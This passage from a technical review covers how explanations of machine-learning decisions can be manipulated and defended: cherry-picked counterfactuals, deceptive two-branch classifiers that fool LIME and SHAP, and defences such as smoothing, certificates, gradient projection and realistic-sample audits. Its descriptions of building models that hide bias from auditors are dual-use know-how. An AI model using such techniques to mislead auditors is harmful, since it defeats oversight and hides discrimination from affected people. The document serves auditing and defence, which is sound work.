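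A provider can also use explanations to discriminate even when its model is fair. Suppose a man and a woman both score 24 at a bank that requires 30 points of everyone. The bank tells the man to pay off 6 thousand of his debt, which he can do from his savings. It tells the woman, who has the same savings and debt, to earn 6 thousand more. Both explanations are correct. An outcome test on the first round of applications would find nothing wrong, because the bank refused both applicants. The difference would appear only later, when the man reapplied successfully while the woman was still waiting for a raise.

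These scenarios are hypothetical, and none of the studies discussed here documents a company that shopped for explanations in practice. The researchers ran the searches themselves on public data, so they have shown only that shopping is possible. The closest evidence from practice comes from interviews that Brughmans and colleagues cite, in which 84% of practitioners said they regularly ran into conflicting explanations. They had no principled way to decide, so they used the method they knew best, which is an arbitrary choice but not a self-serving one. The lack of known cases is only slightly reassuring, though, because someone who receives a correct letter has little reason to investigate.

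### Whether an outsider can detect the choice

*On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* formally defines cherry-picking for counterfactuals. The provider first chooses a set of models, a set of methods and a rule for ranking the results and breaking ties. An explanation is cherry-picked if the same procedure produces another that ranks higher. The provider can disguise this through what the paper calls omittance, which means looking at the results first and then announcing a different, reasonable-sounding rule that ranks its favourite highest.

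In the bank example, a rule of choosing the counterfactual with the fewest changes doesn't narrow the options, because all three change one feature. The bank could instead choose the one with the smallest change. If incomes in its data span 100 thousand, the usual scaling gives a raise of 6 thousand a size of 0.06 and a change of sex a size of 1. The bank would then choose any raise under 100 thousand over a change of sex. It could adopt this rule before seeing any applicants, follow it honestly and almost never mention sex. By the paper's definition, this would not be cherry-picking.

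In the experiments, a provider used DiCE to explain a random forest's predictions on the census data and secretly avoided explanations that changed sex, relationship or marital status. When the provider claimed to report the closest counterfactual, an auditor who reran the procedure found closer ones and exposed the manipulation. When it claimed to report the counterfactual with the fewest changes, checking the first ten people revealed nothing, but a better explanation existed for eight of the first 100.

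What an auditor can establish depends on her access:

| Access | What the auditor can check | What remains hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Full: code, model, seeds and ranking rule | Whether the explanation follows from the stated procedure | Other procedures that the provider tried and did not mention |
| Partial: for example, no seeds or a private model | Whether the explanation is plausible under the stated procedure | Which of many possible runs the provider rejected |
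| Explanations only | Whether they contradict a claim about the model, such as that it is linear | Almost everything else |

To test whether an auditor with partial access could detect that a provider had avoided sensitive features, the researchers varied the random seeds of the model and of DiCE, and averaged the number of changed features over 500 people in each run. In 25 of 100 comparisons, the runs that avoided sensitive features changed fewer features than the unrestricted ones, so an auditor couldn't tell from this average whether a provider had avoided sensitive features.

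But she could count how often sex appears. If unrestricted DiCE changed sex for 2% of people, the chance that it would change sex for none of 500 people would be about 1 in 24,000. She could estimate the 2% by running the program herself. The bank could respectably answer, however, that it left sex out to make the explanations more useful, since applicants cannot act on advice to change their sex. An auditor can therefore prove the omission without proving bad faith, and the absence of sex from such explanations is no evidence that the model ignores it.

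According to the paper, detection is practically infeasible for people who have only the explanations, though they may still discover the discrimination itself. In the bank example, a refused man whose income exceeds his debt by 20 thousand would learn that he needs 2 thousand more. His threshold is therefore 22 thousand, while the woman's is 30 thousand, and they would find the difference of 8 thousand if they compared letters. With many features and a less regular model, two customers would rarely be similar enough for this comparison.

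### Fixing the method, reporting several, or letting the recipient choose

Scientists try to prevent p-hacking by registering their analysis before they see the data. A regulator could similarly make providers fix their explanation method, settings and seeds in advance. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* recommends shared standards for each sector, such as banking. Goethals and colleagues want governments to agree on which method to use in which situation, with input from the people affected. Until then, they want governments to require providers to disclose their methods and settings.

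This would stop a bank from rerunning LIME until sex disappears from the explanation, or from changing methods between customers, but the bank could still choose a model to suit the prescribed method or build one to deceive it, as Slack and colleagues did. The prescribed rule might also hide discrimination by itself, as the rule that prefers the smallest change can. A regulator should therefore test a method on models known to discriminate before making it compulsory. Choosing the method that scores best on tests of explanation quality would still leave room for discretion. *From Flexibility to Manipulation* shows that an evaluator can manipulate the result through the settings of those tests.

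Another remedy is to give the recipient several explanations. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017) suggests offering a diverse range of counterfactuals, since the smallest change is not always the most helpful. In the bank example, all three together would reveal the role of sex. With 100 counterfactuals, the bank would have to select some, and even an honest selection could leave out those involving sex. If there were ten of these and the bank sent five of the 100 at random, the woman would have a 58% chance of seeing none of them. Several conflicting attributions would be even harder to use, because she would have no way to decide between them.

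The recipient could choose the method herself, but then she could shop for an explanation too. In the earlier example where postcode always matched race, conditional Shapley values gave race half the credit even when the model used only postcode. An applicant who suspected racial discrimination would prefer that method, and the bank could correctly reply that its model has no race column. It would be better to let her choose the question. If she asks what the decision would have been with one entry changed, neither side has a method to choose. She would still have to know which entry to ask about, and an independent party would have to confirm that the bank ran its real model.

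## Making attributions stable under small input changes

A regulator who prescribes an explanation method can stop a bank from shopping for a convenient one, but somebody who alters the input slightly may still change the result of the prescribed method. A defence against this should limit how far the attribution can move:

$$D\bigl(a(x),\,a(x+\delta)\bigr)\le B\quad\text{for every }\delta\text{ with }\lVert\delta\rVert\le\rho$$

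As before, a(x) is the attribution and D measures the difference between two attributions. The length of the change δ is ‖δ‖, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The limit is useful if B is small and the radius ρ covers the changes an attacker could make unnoticed.

Researchers offer three kinds of evidence for such a limit. Some report the average movement under random noise, which understates what an attacker can do. Others attack the defended explanation with full knowledge of the defence, which is a harder test, but if the attack fails, a better one may still succeed. A third group proves the limit, which is the only way to cover every possible change, though the proof holds only within the radius ρ.

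### Smoothing the explanation

Dombrowski and colleagues propose β-smoothing, which computes the explanation on a copy of the network with softplus in place of every ReLU. The original network still makes the decisions. Their curvature bound is proportional to β, so they choose a small value, around 1. An older method, SmoothGrad, keeps the network as it is and averages the gradient over N noisy copies of the input:

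$$a(x)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\nabla S(x+\varepsilon_i),\qquad \varepsilon_i\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2 I)$$

For a single ReLU unit, the two methods are nearly the same. The gradient of ReLU(w·x) is w when w·x is positive and zero when it is negative, so averaging over noisy copies gives w times the share of copies in which the unit is active. The gradient of softplus is w times an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. Dombrowski and colleagues prove that the two are equal for noise with a certain bell-shaped distribution p_β, which closely resembles the normal one:

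$$\mathbb{E}_{\varepsilon\sim p_\beta}\bigl[\nabla\,\mathrm{ReLU}(w\cdot(x-\varepsilon))\bigr]=\nabla\,\mathrm{softplus}_{\beta/\lVert w\rVert}(w\cdot x)$$

More noise corresponds to a smaller β. The proof covers only one layer, and the only evidence for deeper networks is that the two kinds of map look similar.

Anna and Ben's bank takes the larger of an applicant's income and savings scores. Anna has 1.00 for income and 0.99 for savings, and Ben has the reverse. Without smoothing, their attributions are (1, 0) and (0, 1). With noise of σ = 0.1, income is the larger score in about 53% of Anna's noisy copies, so SmoothGrad gives her (0.53, 0.47) and Ben (0.47, 0.53).

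Dombrowski and colleagues first tested smoothing on images manipulated by an attacker who had not anticipated it. As they lowered β or added noise, the original map reappeared. They then ran 100 attacks against the smoothed maps themselves. The resulting maps resembled the attacker's target less than attacked unsmoothed maps did, even though the images were changed as much or more. β-smoothing and SmoothGrad worked about equally well, but β-smoothing needs one pass through the network, while SmoothGrad typically needs 10 to 50.

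The second test is more important, but it may make β-smoothing look more effective than it is. For most attribution methods, the attack ran for 500 steps on the β-smoothed map and 1,500 on the unsmoothed map. A smoother function may need fewer steps, but the test doesn't show whether a longer attack would have succeeded.

In *Defense Against Explanation Manipulation*, Tang, Liu and colleagues (2021) doubt that smoothing is enough, because earlier attackers had replaced ReLU with softplus and still changed the maps easily. This objection is weaker than it looks, because those attackers needed a large β to make softplus imitate ReLU, while the defence depends on a small β.

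### Training the network to have stable maps

Another approach is to change the network itself. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Attribution Regularization*, add a penalty to the training loss ℓ:

$$\ell(x)+\lambda\max_{x'\in N(x,\varepsilon)} s\bigl(\mathrm{IG}(x,x')\bigr)$$

N(x, ε) is the set of slightly altered versions of x. IG(x, x′) is the integrated gradients attribution, which divides the change in loss between x and x′ among the pixels, and s measures the size of this attribution.

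Adversarial training, the standard way to protect predictions, trains a network on the worst altered version of each image. It is a special case of this objective. If s adds up the pixels' contributions, completeness makes the total ℓ(x′) − ℓ(x), so with λ = 1 the whole objective becomes the maximum of ℓ(x′), which is the objective of adversarial training. But contributions of +5 and −5 cancel in this sum, so the map can change a great deal without any penalty. Adding up absolute values gives 10 instead of 0, so such changes are penalized. *Enhanced Regularizers for Attributional Robustness* (2020) also treats stable attributions as an extension of the objective for robust predictions.

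In one example, Chen and colleagues attacked the attribution map of a flower photograph. The top 1,000 pixels before and after the attack overlapped by 0.1% for an ordinary network and by about 60% for networks trained with their penalty. They report that, across four image collections, these networks' maps were consistently more stable than those of adversarially trained networks. They also note that the penalty was still large compared with the ordinary loss when training stopped, so the training had only partly achieved its aim.

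The penalty also does not exactly control the change in attribution that a reader sees. That change would equal IG(x, x′) if the path from the baseline to x′ went through x, but the usual straight line generally misses x.

Dombrowski's group proposed a curvature penalty that targets the cause more directly by adding λ‖H‖², the squared norm of the Hessian weighted by λ, to the loss. A 224 by 224 colour image has 150,528 values, so H has about 23 billion entries and one has to estimate its norm, for example by multiplying H by random vectors. The network also needs smooth activation functions in place of ReLU.

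Tang and colleagues avoid second derivatives with a method called ATEX. It moves each training image a little along its own attribution and then sideways, at right angles to it, and trains the network to give the same prediction after the sideways step as before it. If the output changes only along one direction, the gradient can change in length but must keep pointing that way. On the FashionMNIST pictures of clothing, they attacked the maps of an ATEX network and of a network that only had softplus units:

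| Size of the attack | Rank correlation, ATEX | Rank correlation, softplus only | Accuracy, ATEX |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.77 | 0.71 | 88.4% |
| 0.04 | 0.72 | 0.62 | 87.8% |
| 0.08 | 0.69 | 0.54 | 87.0% |

ATEX helped most against large attacks. However, Tang and colleagues always set the size of the training steps equal to the size of the attack, so the network was trained for the same size of attack it was tested on.

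Making explanations stable in this way would change the results for some applicants, which accuracy figures may not show. ATEX takes its directions from SmoothGrad, which for Anna gives roughly equal weight to income and savings. A sideways step might therefore raise her savings score to 1.04 and lower her income score to about 0.96. The bank's rule would now give her 1.04, but ATEX would train the new model to keep her at 1.00. The explanation becomes stable because the new model behaves more like an average of the two scores.

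### Whether robust predictions bring stable maps

Many developers already use adversarial training to protect predictions, but it did little to stabilise attribution maps in a test on handwritten digits by Levine, Singla and Feizi (2019), reported in *Certifiably Robust Interpretation in Deep Learning*. After an attack on the map, 58.5% of the top quarter of pixels stayed in the top quarter for the adversarially trained network, compared with 57.3% for an ordinary one and 25% expected by chance. Training a network against attacks on the map itself raised the figure above 80%. The test used one small network, and the attack was strong enough to change every pixel by at least a tenth of the brightness range, so adversarial training might still help against subtler attacks.

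Other studies that seem to favour robust networks measure properties other than stability. Nourelahi, Kotthoff and colleagues (2022), in *How explainable are adversarially-robust CNNs?*, compared 12 ImageNet networks and found that adversarial training made gradient maps better at locating the main object. It made no significant difference to Grad-CAM-type maps or to maps made by hiding parts of the image. With adversarial training, ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 76% to 56% and DenseNet-161's from 77% to 66%.

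Etmann, Lunz and colleagues (2019), in *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability*, explain why such maps look clearer. For a simple linear classifier, the smallest change that reverses the decision has length

$$\lVert x\rVert\,\lvert\cos\theta\rvert$$

where θ is the angle between the image and the gradient. A more robust classifier therefore has a gradient that looks more like the image. In deep networks, they found the same relation only on average. But a linear classifier has the same gradient for every input, so its map cannot move whether the classifier is robust or not. A map that resembles the picture may please its reader without being any more stable.

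### Certificates and their radius

A certificate proves a limit on how much the attribution can change near a particular input. The simplest one, which Levine and colleagues attribute to Lee and colleagues (2019), gives the radius within which a ReLU network's gradient stays the same. Anna's gradient stays at (1, 0) until income and savings are equal, about 0.007 away. The certificate is correct but covers only a small region, because a fragile map has a kink nearby.

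Levine and colleagues therefore certify a smoothed map. They make noisy copies of the image, mark the highest-scoring pixels in each copy's map with 1 and the others with 0, and average the results. A pixel's score h is then the share of copies in which it was near the top. A change of length ρ can move Φ⁻¹(h) by at most ρ/σ, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Pixel i is therefore certain to stay ahead of pixel j if

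$$\Phi\Bigl(\Phi^{-1}(h_i)-\frac{2\rho}{\sigma}\Bigr)\ge h_j$$

The factor of 2 allows for one pixel falling while the other rises. If the attack is a fifth as large as σ, a pixel that was near the top in 90% of copies stays ahead of every pixel that was near the top in 81% or less.

These comparisons guarantee that a minimum number of the original top K pixels stay in the top K. Suppose K is 100 and the 60th pixel is certain to stay ahead of the 140th. Only 39 pixels lie between ranks 100 and 140. If all the newcomers to the top 100 come from these 39, at least 61 of the original pixels remain. If any newcomer comes from rank 140 or below, the new top 100 must also include all of the first 60, because they are ahead of that pixel. At least 60 of the original pixels therefore remain in either case.

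The guarantee requires many noisy copies of the input. With the usual 50, two scores that range from 0 to 1 would have to differ by 0.79 just to allow for sampling error, so Levine and colleagues used 8,192. Even with that many, ordinary SmoothGrad without the marking step gave almost useless guarantees.

Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2025), in *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing*, certify each pixel separately, for any attribution method. They call a pixel important if it is in the top K% in more than 75% of noisy copies, unimportant if it is outside the top K% in more than 75%, and leave it grey otherwise. The certified radius is

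$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(0.75)\approx 0.15\times 0.674\approx 0.10$$

According to the theorem as printed, a certified pixel keeps its class everywhere within this radius, but the proof supports only the slightly weaker claim that the class keeps a majority of the copies. A pixel at 76% could fall to about 65% after a change of 0.05 and turn grey, but it cannot switch from important to unimportant.

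An 8-bit image stores each colour value as one of 256 levels, so these radii can be translated into changes an attacker could make. The last row assumes that both radii use brightness values from 0 to 1, as Levine and colleagues state for theirs.

| | Levine and colleagues | Anani and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What the certificate guarantees | At least a certain number of the top K pixels stay in the top K | A particular pixel stays in the top K%, or outside it, in most noisy copies |
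| Radius | 0.03 | 0.10 |
| Noisy copies per image | 8,192 | 100 |
| Confidence | 95% | 99.9% |
| Values an attacker can change by one level, out of 150,528 | 58 | 650 |

The attacks of Ghorbani and colleagues could change every value by 8 levels, which is a length of about 12, or 120 times the larger radius. Certifying a change that large with the 75% rule would require a σ of about 18, which is 18 times the whole brightness range. Levine and colleagues found that their certificate was too cautious for large attacks, so smoothing may protect a map well beyond the proved radius. But for attacks this large, the evidence of protection still comes from failed attacks rather than from proof.

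Many methods did not qualify even at 0.10. On ResNet-18, Anani and colleagues could certify almost no pixels for plain gradients or integrated gradients computed at the input. RISE, which hides random parts of the image and records the network's output, had the most certified pixels, followed by LRP. Two networks had classified all 100 test images with high confidence, so the figures might be lower for less clear images.

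Anani and colleagues also describe a certificate by Dhurandhar and colleagues (2024). It identifies a region around the input in which a fixed explanation keeps a required level of fidelity to the model, rather than measuring how far an explanation can move. This is closer to what an applicant needs, because it covers whether the explanation is right as well as whether it stays the same.

### Stability is not truth

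A map that gives every pixel the same score for every image is perfectly stable but useless. Anani and colleagues found a similar problem when they computed gradients at the last spatial layer of ResNet-18. The resulting maps were almost constant grid patterns, yet they had some of the highest shares of certified pixels. When the researchers arranged four photographs in a square and explained the class of one, the certified important pixels fell in that photograph about as often as expected by chance.

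The bank with the tax column is a more serious case. Its model is linear, so a certificate for its gradient would hold at any radius, but the certified attribution would still hide how much gender matters. None of these defences protects against a provider who builds the misleading attribution into the model.

Smoothing also changes the subject of the explanation. The average of the gradients is the gradient of the average,

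$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[\nabla S(x+\varepsilon)\bigr]=\nabla\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[S(x+\varepsilon)\bigr]$$

so SmoothGrad correctly explains a model that averages its score over noisy applications, which the bank does not use. If Anna's income score rose by 0.10, her real score would rise by 0.10, as the plain gradient predicts. SmoothGrad predicts 0.05. For a fall of the same size, which lowers her real score by only 0.01, SmoothGrad comes closer than the plain gradient. The smoothed map is a compromise over the neighbourhood, which suits some questions better than others. A bank could remove the mismatch by using the smoothed model for its decisions too, if it accepted the effect on accuracy.

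A defence therefore needs a separate test of whether the map is right, but the usual tests have problems too. The removal test removes the highest-scoring pixels and measures how fast the network's confidence falls. Another test adds them to an empty image and measures how fast confidence rises. Nourelahi and colleagues found that the first test favoured adversarially trained networks and the second favoured ordinary ones, largely because the networks differ in how confident they are to begin with. Anani and colleagues used the removal test and the four-photograph test alongside their certificates, and RISE and LRP did best overall, which supports these two methods better than stability alone would.

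### When useful advice has to jump

For some purposes, an explanation cannot be stable without failing at its job. Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2022), in *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust*, consider people who want to change a decision. Suppose a person can change her input x by at most a distance r. An attribution is recourse sensitive if, whenever some reachable input y would give her what she wants, it points towards such an input:

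$$a(x)=\alpha\,(y-x)\quad\text{for some }\alpha>0$$

An attribution is recourse sensitive if it points towards an input within distance r that gives the user the outcome they want. If there are several such inputs, it can point to any of them, and if there are none, it can take any value. Fokkema and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions and for any r above zero, there is a continuous model for which no attribution is both recourse sensitive and continuous. Suppose a defence ensures that the attribution changes by at most B when the input changes by at most ρ. If B shrinks to zero along with ρ, the attribution is continuous, so the theorem applies to that defence.

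One of their examples shows how the proof works in one dimension. A website accepts a profile picture only if the person stands out from the background. Let x be the brightness of the background minus that of the person, and suppose the website requires x² to be at least 0.25, so x must be at least 0.5 or at most −0.5. A user can change x by up to 0.6.

- If x is between −0.5 and −0.1, only a darker background will work, so the attribution must be negative.
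- If x is between 0.1 and 0.5, only a lighter background will work, so it must be positive.
- From −0.1 to 0.1, either will work, so it may have either sign but cannot be zero.

A continuous attribution that is negative on the left and positive on the right must be zero somewhere in between. At that point, a user who has two ways to succeed would get no advice from it.

SmoothGrad is continuous, so it must sometimes fail to show a user how to change the output. For x² it gives 2x, which is zero at x = 0 and so indicates no direction. Integrated gradients can point the wrong way. For the function e^(−x²) with a baseline of zero, its score is negative at every x except zero. A user at a large positive x who wants to lower the output would read this as advice to move left, which raises it. Fokkema and colleagues also tested real images. For one rejected image, plain gradients, SmoothGrad, integrated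 gradients, LIME and SHAP all produced flat maps, although a darker background would have got it accepted.

The theorem shows only that such models exist. Linear classifiers allow both properties, as does any continuous model whose accepted inputs form a convex set, meaning that the straight line between any two accepted inputs stays in the set. For these models, an explanation can point to the nearest accepted input, which changes gradually as the applicant's features change. Fokkema and colleagues nevertheless expect the conflict in most non-trivial models, because adding a single squared feature to a linear model can cause it. The theorem does not apply to explanations that serve another purpose, such as dividing a score among the features.

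The bank that takes the larger of income and savings has this conflict. Suppose it approves everyone who reaches 0.95, and applicants can improve their scores by a total distance of at most 0.06. Someone with 0.90 for income and 0.88 for savings can succeed only by raising income, and someone with those scores swapped can succeed only by raising savings. An applicant with 0.90 for both can succeed by raising either one, but if she divides her effort equally, both scores reach only 0.94 and the bank refuses her. The advice therefore has to jump somewhere between the first two applicants. If the bank instead required 0.95 in both scores, the accepted applicants would form a convex set and the advice could change smoothly.

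Fokkema and colleagues would give up continuity before recourse, because the purpose of such an explanation is to provide recourse. They also suggest returning a set of options instead of a single direction. The bank could then tell the applicant who scores 0.90 on both that raising either score would be enough, and her letter would have one option in common with each neighbouring applicant's letter.

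## Detecting deceptive models and repairing the explainer

A defence against small input changes limits how much an attribution can change, but a provider who builds a deceptive model wants the attribution to stay the same. Explainers attribute nearly every decision of the two-branch models built by Slack and colleagues to the same decoy feature, so similar people get similar, false explanations. If an auditor averages over more noisy copies of an input to stabilise the result, most of the extra outputs come from the innocent branch.

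She has two better options. She can query the model only on realistic applicants, so that the innocent branch rarely produces the output. Or she can compare the model's outputs on real and artificial inputs, and treat a mismatch as evidence of deception.

### Projecting a gradient onto the data

The predictions on real data fix a model's slopes along the data manifold but not the slopes at right angles to it. Anders and colleagues therefore delete the second kind from the explanation, a method they call tangent-space projection. If the manifold is flat and v is the only direction at right angles to it, the projection of a gradient w is

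$$Pw=w-\frac{w\cdot v}{v\cdot v}\,v$$

In their bank example, tax is always 0.4 times income, so v = (0, 0.4, −1) and v·v = 1.16. The bank hid its use of gender by adding 1,000 times v to the honest weights:

| | Honest model | Manipulated model |
|---|---|---|
| Weights on gender, income and tax | (0.9, 0.1, 0) | (0.9, 400.1, −1000) |
| w·v | 0.04 | 1160.04 |
| Multiple of v to subtract | 0.034 | 1000.034 |
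| Projected weights | (0.9, 0.086, 0.034) | (0.9, 0.086, 0.034) |

Gender is again the main factor, with 88% of the total weight. A different multiplier would not help the bank, because the projection removes any multiple of v.

The projected weights include 0.034 for tax, although the honest model ignores tax. When a real applicant's income rises by 1, her tax rises by 0.4, and the projected weights correctly predict that her score rises by 0.086 + 0.4 × 0.034 ≈ 0.1. But because income and tax always move together, we can't tell from real applications which column the model uses, and the projection attributes part of the effect to each.

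The example also depends on knowing v in advance. For images v is unknown, so Anders and colleagues estimated the surface from data. For the handwritten digits and the clothing pictures, they fitted a flat surface through each image and its nearest neighbours in the training set. This failed for CIFAR-10, where a photograph's nearest neighbours can show something quite different. They instead trained an autoencoder for each class (a network that compresses and reconstructs images) and measured how its output changed when the compressed version changed. This took about 48 hours on four Tesla P100 graphics processors. They expect the method to be difficult and take a lot of computation for larger images, such as those in ImageNet.

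At the bank, the nearest-neighbour method could wrongly remove gender from the explanation. Gender is coded −1 or 1, while income runs from 0 to 1 and tax from 0 to 0.4. Any two women are therefore at most 1.08 apart, while a woman and a man are at least 2 apart. If there are enough women in the data, all of a woman's nearest neighbours are women. Gender doesn't vary among them, so a surface fitted only to the variation in this group would leave gender out, and the projection would reduce its score to zero. An auditor has to treat yes-or-no features separately, for example by changing them directly.

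On images, the projected maps of the honest and manipulated networks looked alike and were less noisy than the ordinary maps. Anders and colleagues then simulated a provider who knows about the projection by training networks to make the projected map itself show the number 42. They report that the projected maps were considerably harder to manipulate than ordinary ones, including in a run that gave the false map more than twice as much weight in training.

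This is good evidence against that form of training, but not a guarantee. The projected maps of two models must be identical only if the models agree exactly on the whole manifold. A ripple 0.001 high with waves about 0.006 long has a slope of up to 1, which is steeper than the bank's weight on gender. Such a ripple would change almost no decisions, but it could still distort a gradient along the surface.

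### Realistic copies for LIME and SHAP

LIME and SHAP need a different repair because they query the model on altered copies of a person's record. In *Better sampling in explanation methods can prevent dieselgate-like deception*, Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja (2021) replaced these copies with records from generators that learn which values occur together. They tried three generators, based on an autoencoder, a network of bell-shaped curves (an RBF network) and a forest of random trees. They also tested IME, an older method that estimates Shapley values by mixing the person's values with those of individual real records.

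They repeated Slack and colleagues' attack on the same three data sets, and also let the attacker train its detector on each generator's records. The table shows how often the explanation ranked the protected feature first when there was one decoy. "Forest" is the generator that worked best overall. The version used for LIME and SHAP samples from the whole data set, and the version used for IME fills in missing values.

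| Explainer and its copies | Copies the attacker prepared for | COMPAS | German Credit | Communities and Crime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME, usual | Usual | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| LIME, forest | Usual | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| LIME, forest | Forest | 100% | 92% | 0% |
| SHAP, usual | Usual | 43% | 10% | 18% |
| SHAP, forest | Usual | 93% | 28% | 24% |
| SHAP, forest | Forest | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| IME, usual | Usual | 77% | 67% | 8% |
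| IME, forest | Forest | 75% | 64% | 0% |

The repair worked very well for LIME on two data sets and failed completely on the third, the communities data. Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja suspect that the generators missed strict rules in that data, such as population shares that must add up to 1, while the attacker's detector learned them. SHAP improved against an unprepared attacker but not against a prepared one. SHAP combines some of the person's values with values from a generated record, and the combination can be unrealistic even if both records are realistic. The abstract's claim that better sampling prevents malicious manipulation is therefore too broad.

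The results depend heavily on whether the provider knows which generator the auditor uses. With the RBF generator, LIME ranked the protected feature first for everyone in the COMPAS and German Credit tests when the provider had prepared for the usual copies, but for nobody when the provider had prepared for the RBF generator. An auditor could keep her choice secret, but she would also have to choose well, because with the autoencoder LIME never ranked gender first on German Credit, whatever the provider had prepared for.

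Better copies also reduce how often a deceptive model can apply its biased rule, because its detector misclassifies more real people as artificial inputs and the model then uses its harmless rule for them. On COMPAS, a provider could apply the biased rule to 98% of defendants when preparing for LIME's usual copies, but to only 54% when preparing for the forest's copies. For SHAP, the share fell from 80% to 43%.

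The prepared model used race for only 43% of defendants in the SHAP test, so 43% is a fairer target for SHAP than 100%. SHAP named race for 20%. LIME named race for every defendant, though the model had used it for only about half. That would alert an auditor, but the explanation is wrong for many individual defendants. Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja argue that a few undeceived explanations are enough to raise the alarm. On COMPAS, 20% of the test group is about 125 people, which supports their argument, but on the other two data sets the prepared attacker left SHAP with no undeceived explanations.

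Realistic copies have the same drawback as the projection. If every copy has tax at 0.4 times income, LIME's linear model fits equally well whether it puts the weight on income, on tax or on both. A version that settles ties by preferring small weights gives income 0.086 and tax 0.034, as the projection does. This is harmless with tax, but if postcode always matched race, the explanation couldn't show whether the bank used postcode or race.

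For unmanipulated models, the new copies changed the SHAP and IME explanations very little but changed the LIME explanations considerably. An auditor who switches to the repaired LIME should therefore not treat a difference from the bank's own LIME scores as a sign of dishonesty.

### Comparing answers on real and artificial records

Carmichael and Scheirer look for the two-branch model directly, without changing LIME or SHAP. Their auditor sees only the model's decisions, not its probabilities, and doesn't know what kind of model it is. She has collected her own realistic records. The provider doesn't know which explainer she uses or when the audit happens, but it can exploit weaknesses that the common explainers share.

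The auditor first asks the model to decide her real records. For any other record, she finds the nearest of these and splits them into those with the same decision and those with the opposite one. If d_same and d_other are the typical distances to the two groups, the record's score is

$$s=\frac{d_{\text{other}}}{d_{\text{other}}+d_{\text{same}}}$$

A record scores 1 if all its neighbours got the same decision it did. If the neighbours with the same decision are at distance 3 and those with the opposite decision are at distance 1, the score is 0.25, and the record's decision looks inconsistent with its neighbours'.

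She then compares the scores of real records with those of the explainer's copies. The test statistic is essentially the drop in average score from the real records to the copies. A large drop suggests that the model follows a different rule on the copies.

| Data | Explainer | No deception | One decoy | Two decoys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | LIME | 0.11 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| | SHAP | −0.02 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
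| German Credit | LIME | 0.07 | 0.18 | not tested |
| | SHAP | −0.05 | 0.12 | not tested |
| Communities and Crime | LIME | 0.09 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| | SHAP | 0.00 | 0.13 | 0.12 |

Carmichael and Scheirer report that they detected every attack without a false alarm, testing five deceptive models and three others for each explainer. With SHAP, any threshold from just above 0 to 0.12 separates the deceptive models from the others. With LIME, the threshold has to lie between 0.11 and 0.12, and nobody could have chosen it that precisely before seeing the results. Setting a separate threshold for each data set would widen the range that works, but the auditor would need an honest model of the same kind to do so.

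The non-deceptive models were also unusually simple, because each followed a rule based on a single feature. A neural network not designed to deceive may behave erratically on unrealistic inputs, and so show a sizeable drop. These experiments don't show how often this would happen.

The second part of the method repairs the explanation. The auditor sets a cutoff from the lowest scores among her real records, throws away any copy that falls below it, and generates new ones until she has enough. Carmichael and Scheirer measured how well the resulting rankings matched the features the model really used. For LIME on COMPAS, this measure was 0.31 with no deception, 0.23 with one decoy, and 0.30 after the repair. For SHAP, it fell from 0.29 to 0.24 and rose back up to 0.28. In the COMPAS charts, race returned to the top features.

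The method needs fairly little data. On COMPAS, it worked almost as well with a tenth of the records, and its results became consistent after about a thousand artificial queries, whereas LIME and SHAP make millions to explain the whole test set. Carmichael and Scheirer still advise the auditor to send queries slowly to avoid making the provider suspicious. They did not test a provider that deceives only some of the time, and they cite work on image explanations where infrequent manipulation was hard to detect.

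Another repair is a variant of SHAP that compares each person with a local reference group instead of the whole population, which reduced the effect of the attack. A variant of LIME called CLIME lets experts specify rules that every perturbed copy of an input must satisfy. CLIME might suit the communities data, where the population shares must add up to 1, but it works only on discrete data and requires someone who knows the rules.

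### Multiplying LIME by SHAP

LIME and SHAP fail in different ways as the attacker's detector improves, so Chauhan and colleagues combined them in SHLIME, which multiplies each feature's LIME score by its SHAP score. In their COMPAS test, the accuracy of its explanations stayed above 0.8 until the detector's F1 score reached about 0.75, and then fell more gradually than LIME's.

This is a small improvement in the range that matters least, because a provider can easily build a better detector than that against LIME. Multiplying the scores is also a poor choice, because a strong attack can reduce LIME's coefficient for race to zero, which makes the product zero whatever SHAP's score is. An auditor combining the methods would do better to investigate any feature that either one ranks highly.

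Chauhan and colleagues used detectors trained against LIME or SHAP, not one trained against SHLIME, and they acknowledge that this prevents a fair comparison. They also haven't tested how well SHLIME explains ordinary models.

### Scores for the quality of an explanation

In a 2026 paper, Rawal and colleagues tested whether an auditor could expose a false explanation by giving it a quality score. They used ten deceptive models on the three data sets and wrote competing explanations by hand, each naming a single feature. The true explanation named the protected feature, and they checked whether each score rated it above the decoys.

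Two common scores measure how much a model's output changes when some of a person's features are changed. PGI measures the effect of changing the features that the explanation calls important, which should be large, and PGU measures the effect of changing the rest, which should be small. Both are computed from artificial inputs, so a two-branch model can distort them as it distorts LIME's explanations. A decoy explanation got at least as good a PGI score as the true one in three of the ten cases, and at least as good a PGU score in seven. For the German Credit model built to deceive LIME, PGI was 0.148 for the explanation that named the decoy and 0.032 for the one that named gender.

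AXE, the researchers' own score, made no such error. It predicts each decision from those of similar people, and had earlier shown how strongly these models relied on the protected feature. It uses only real records, so the model's behaviour on artificial ones can't affect it. In the German Credit case, it gave gender 1.00 and the decoy 0.68.

The ten cases were easy for AXE because each model used one feature for almost every real decision and most of the decoys were random numbers. A bank's model that used sex as one factor among twenty would be a much harder test. AXE also can't distinguish race from a postcode that always matches it, because AXE measures how well a feature predicts decisions rather than whether the model uses that feature. Like FRAUD-Detect, AXE needs the decisions made about real people, which are already enough for an outcome test.

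### What the provider can still do, and what the auditor must know

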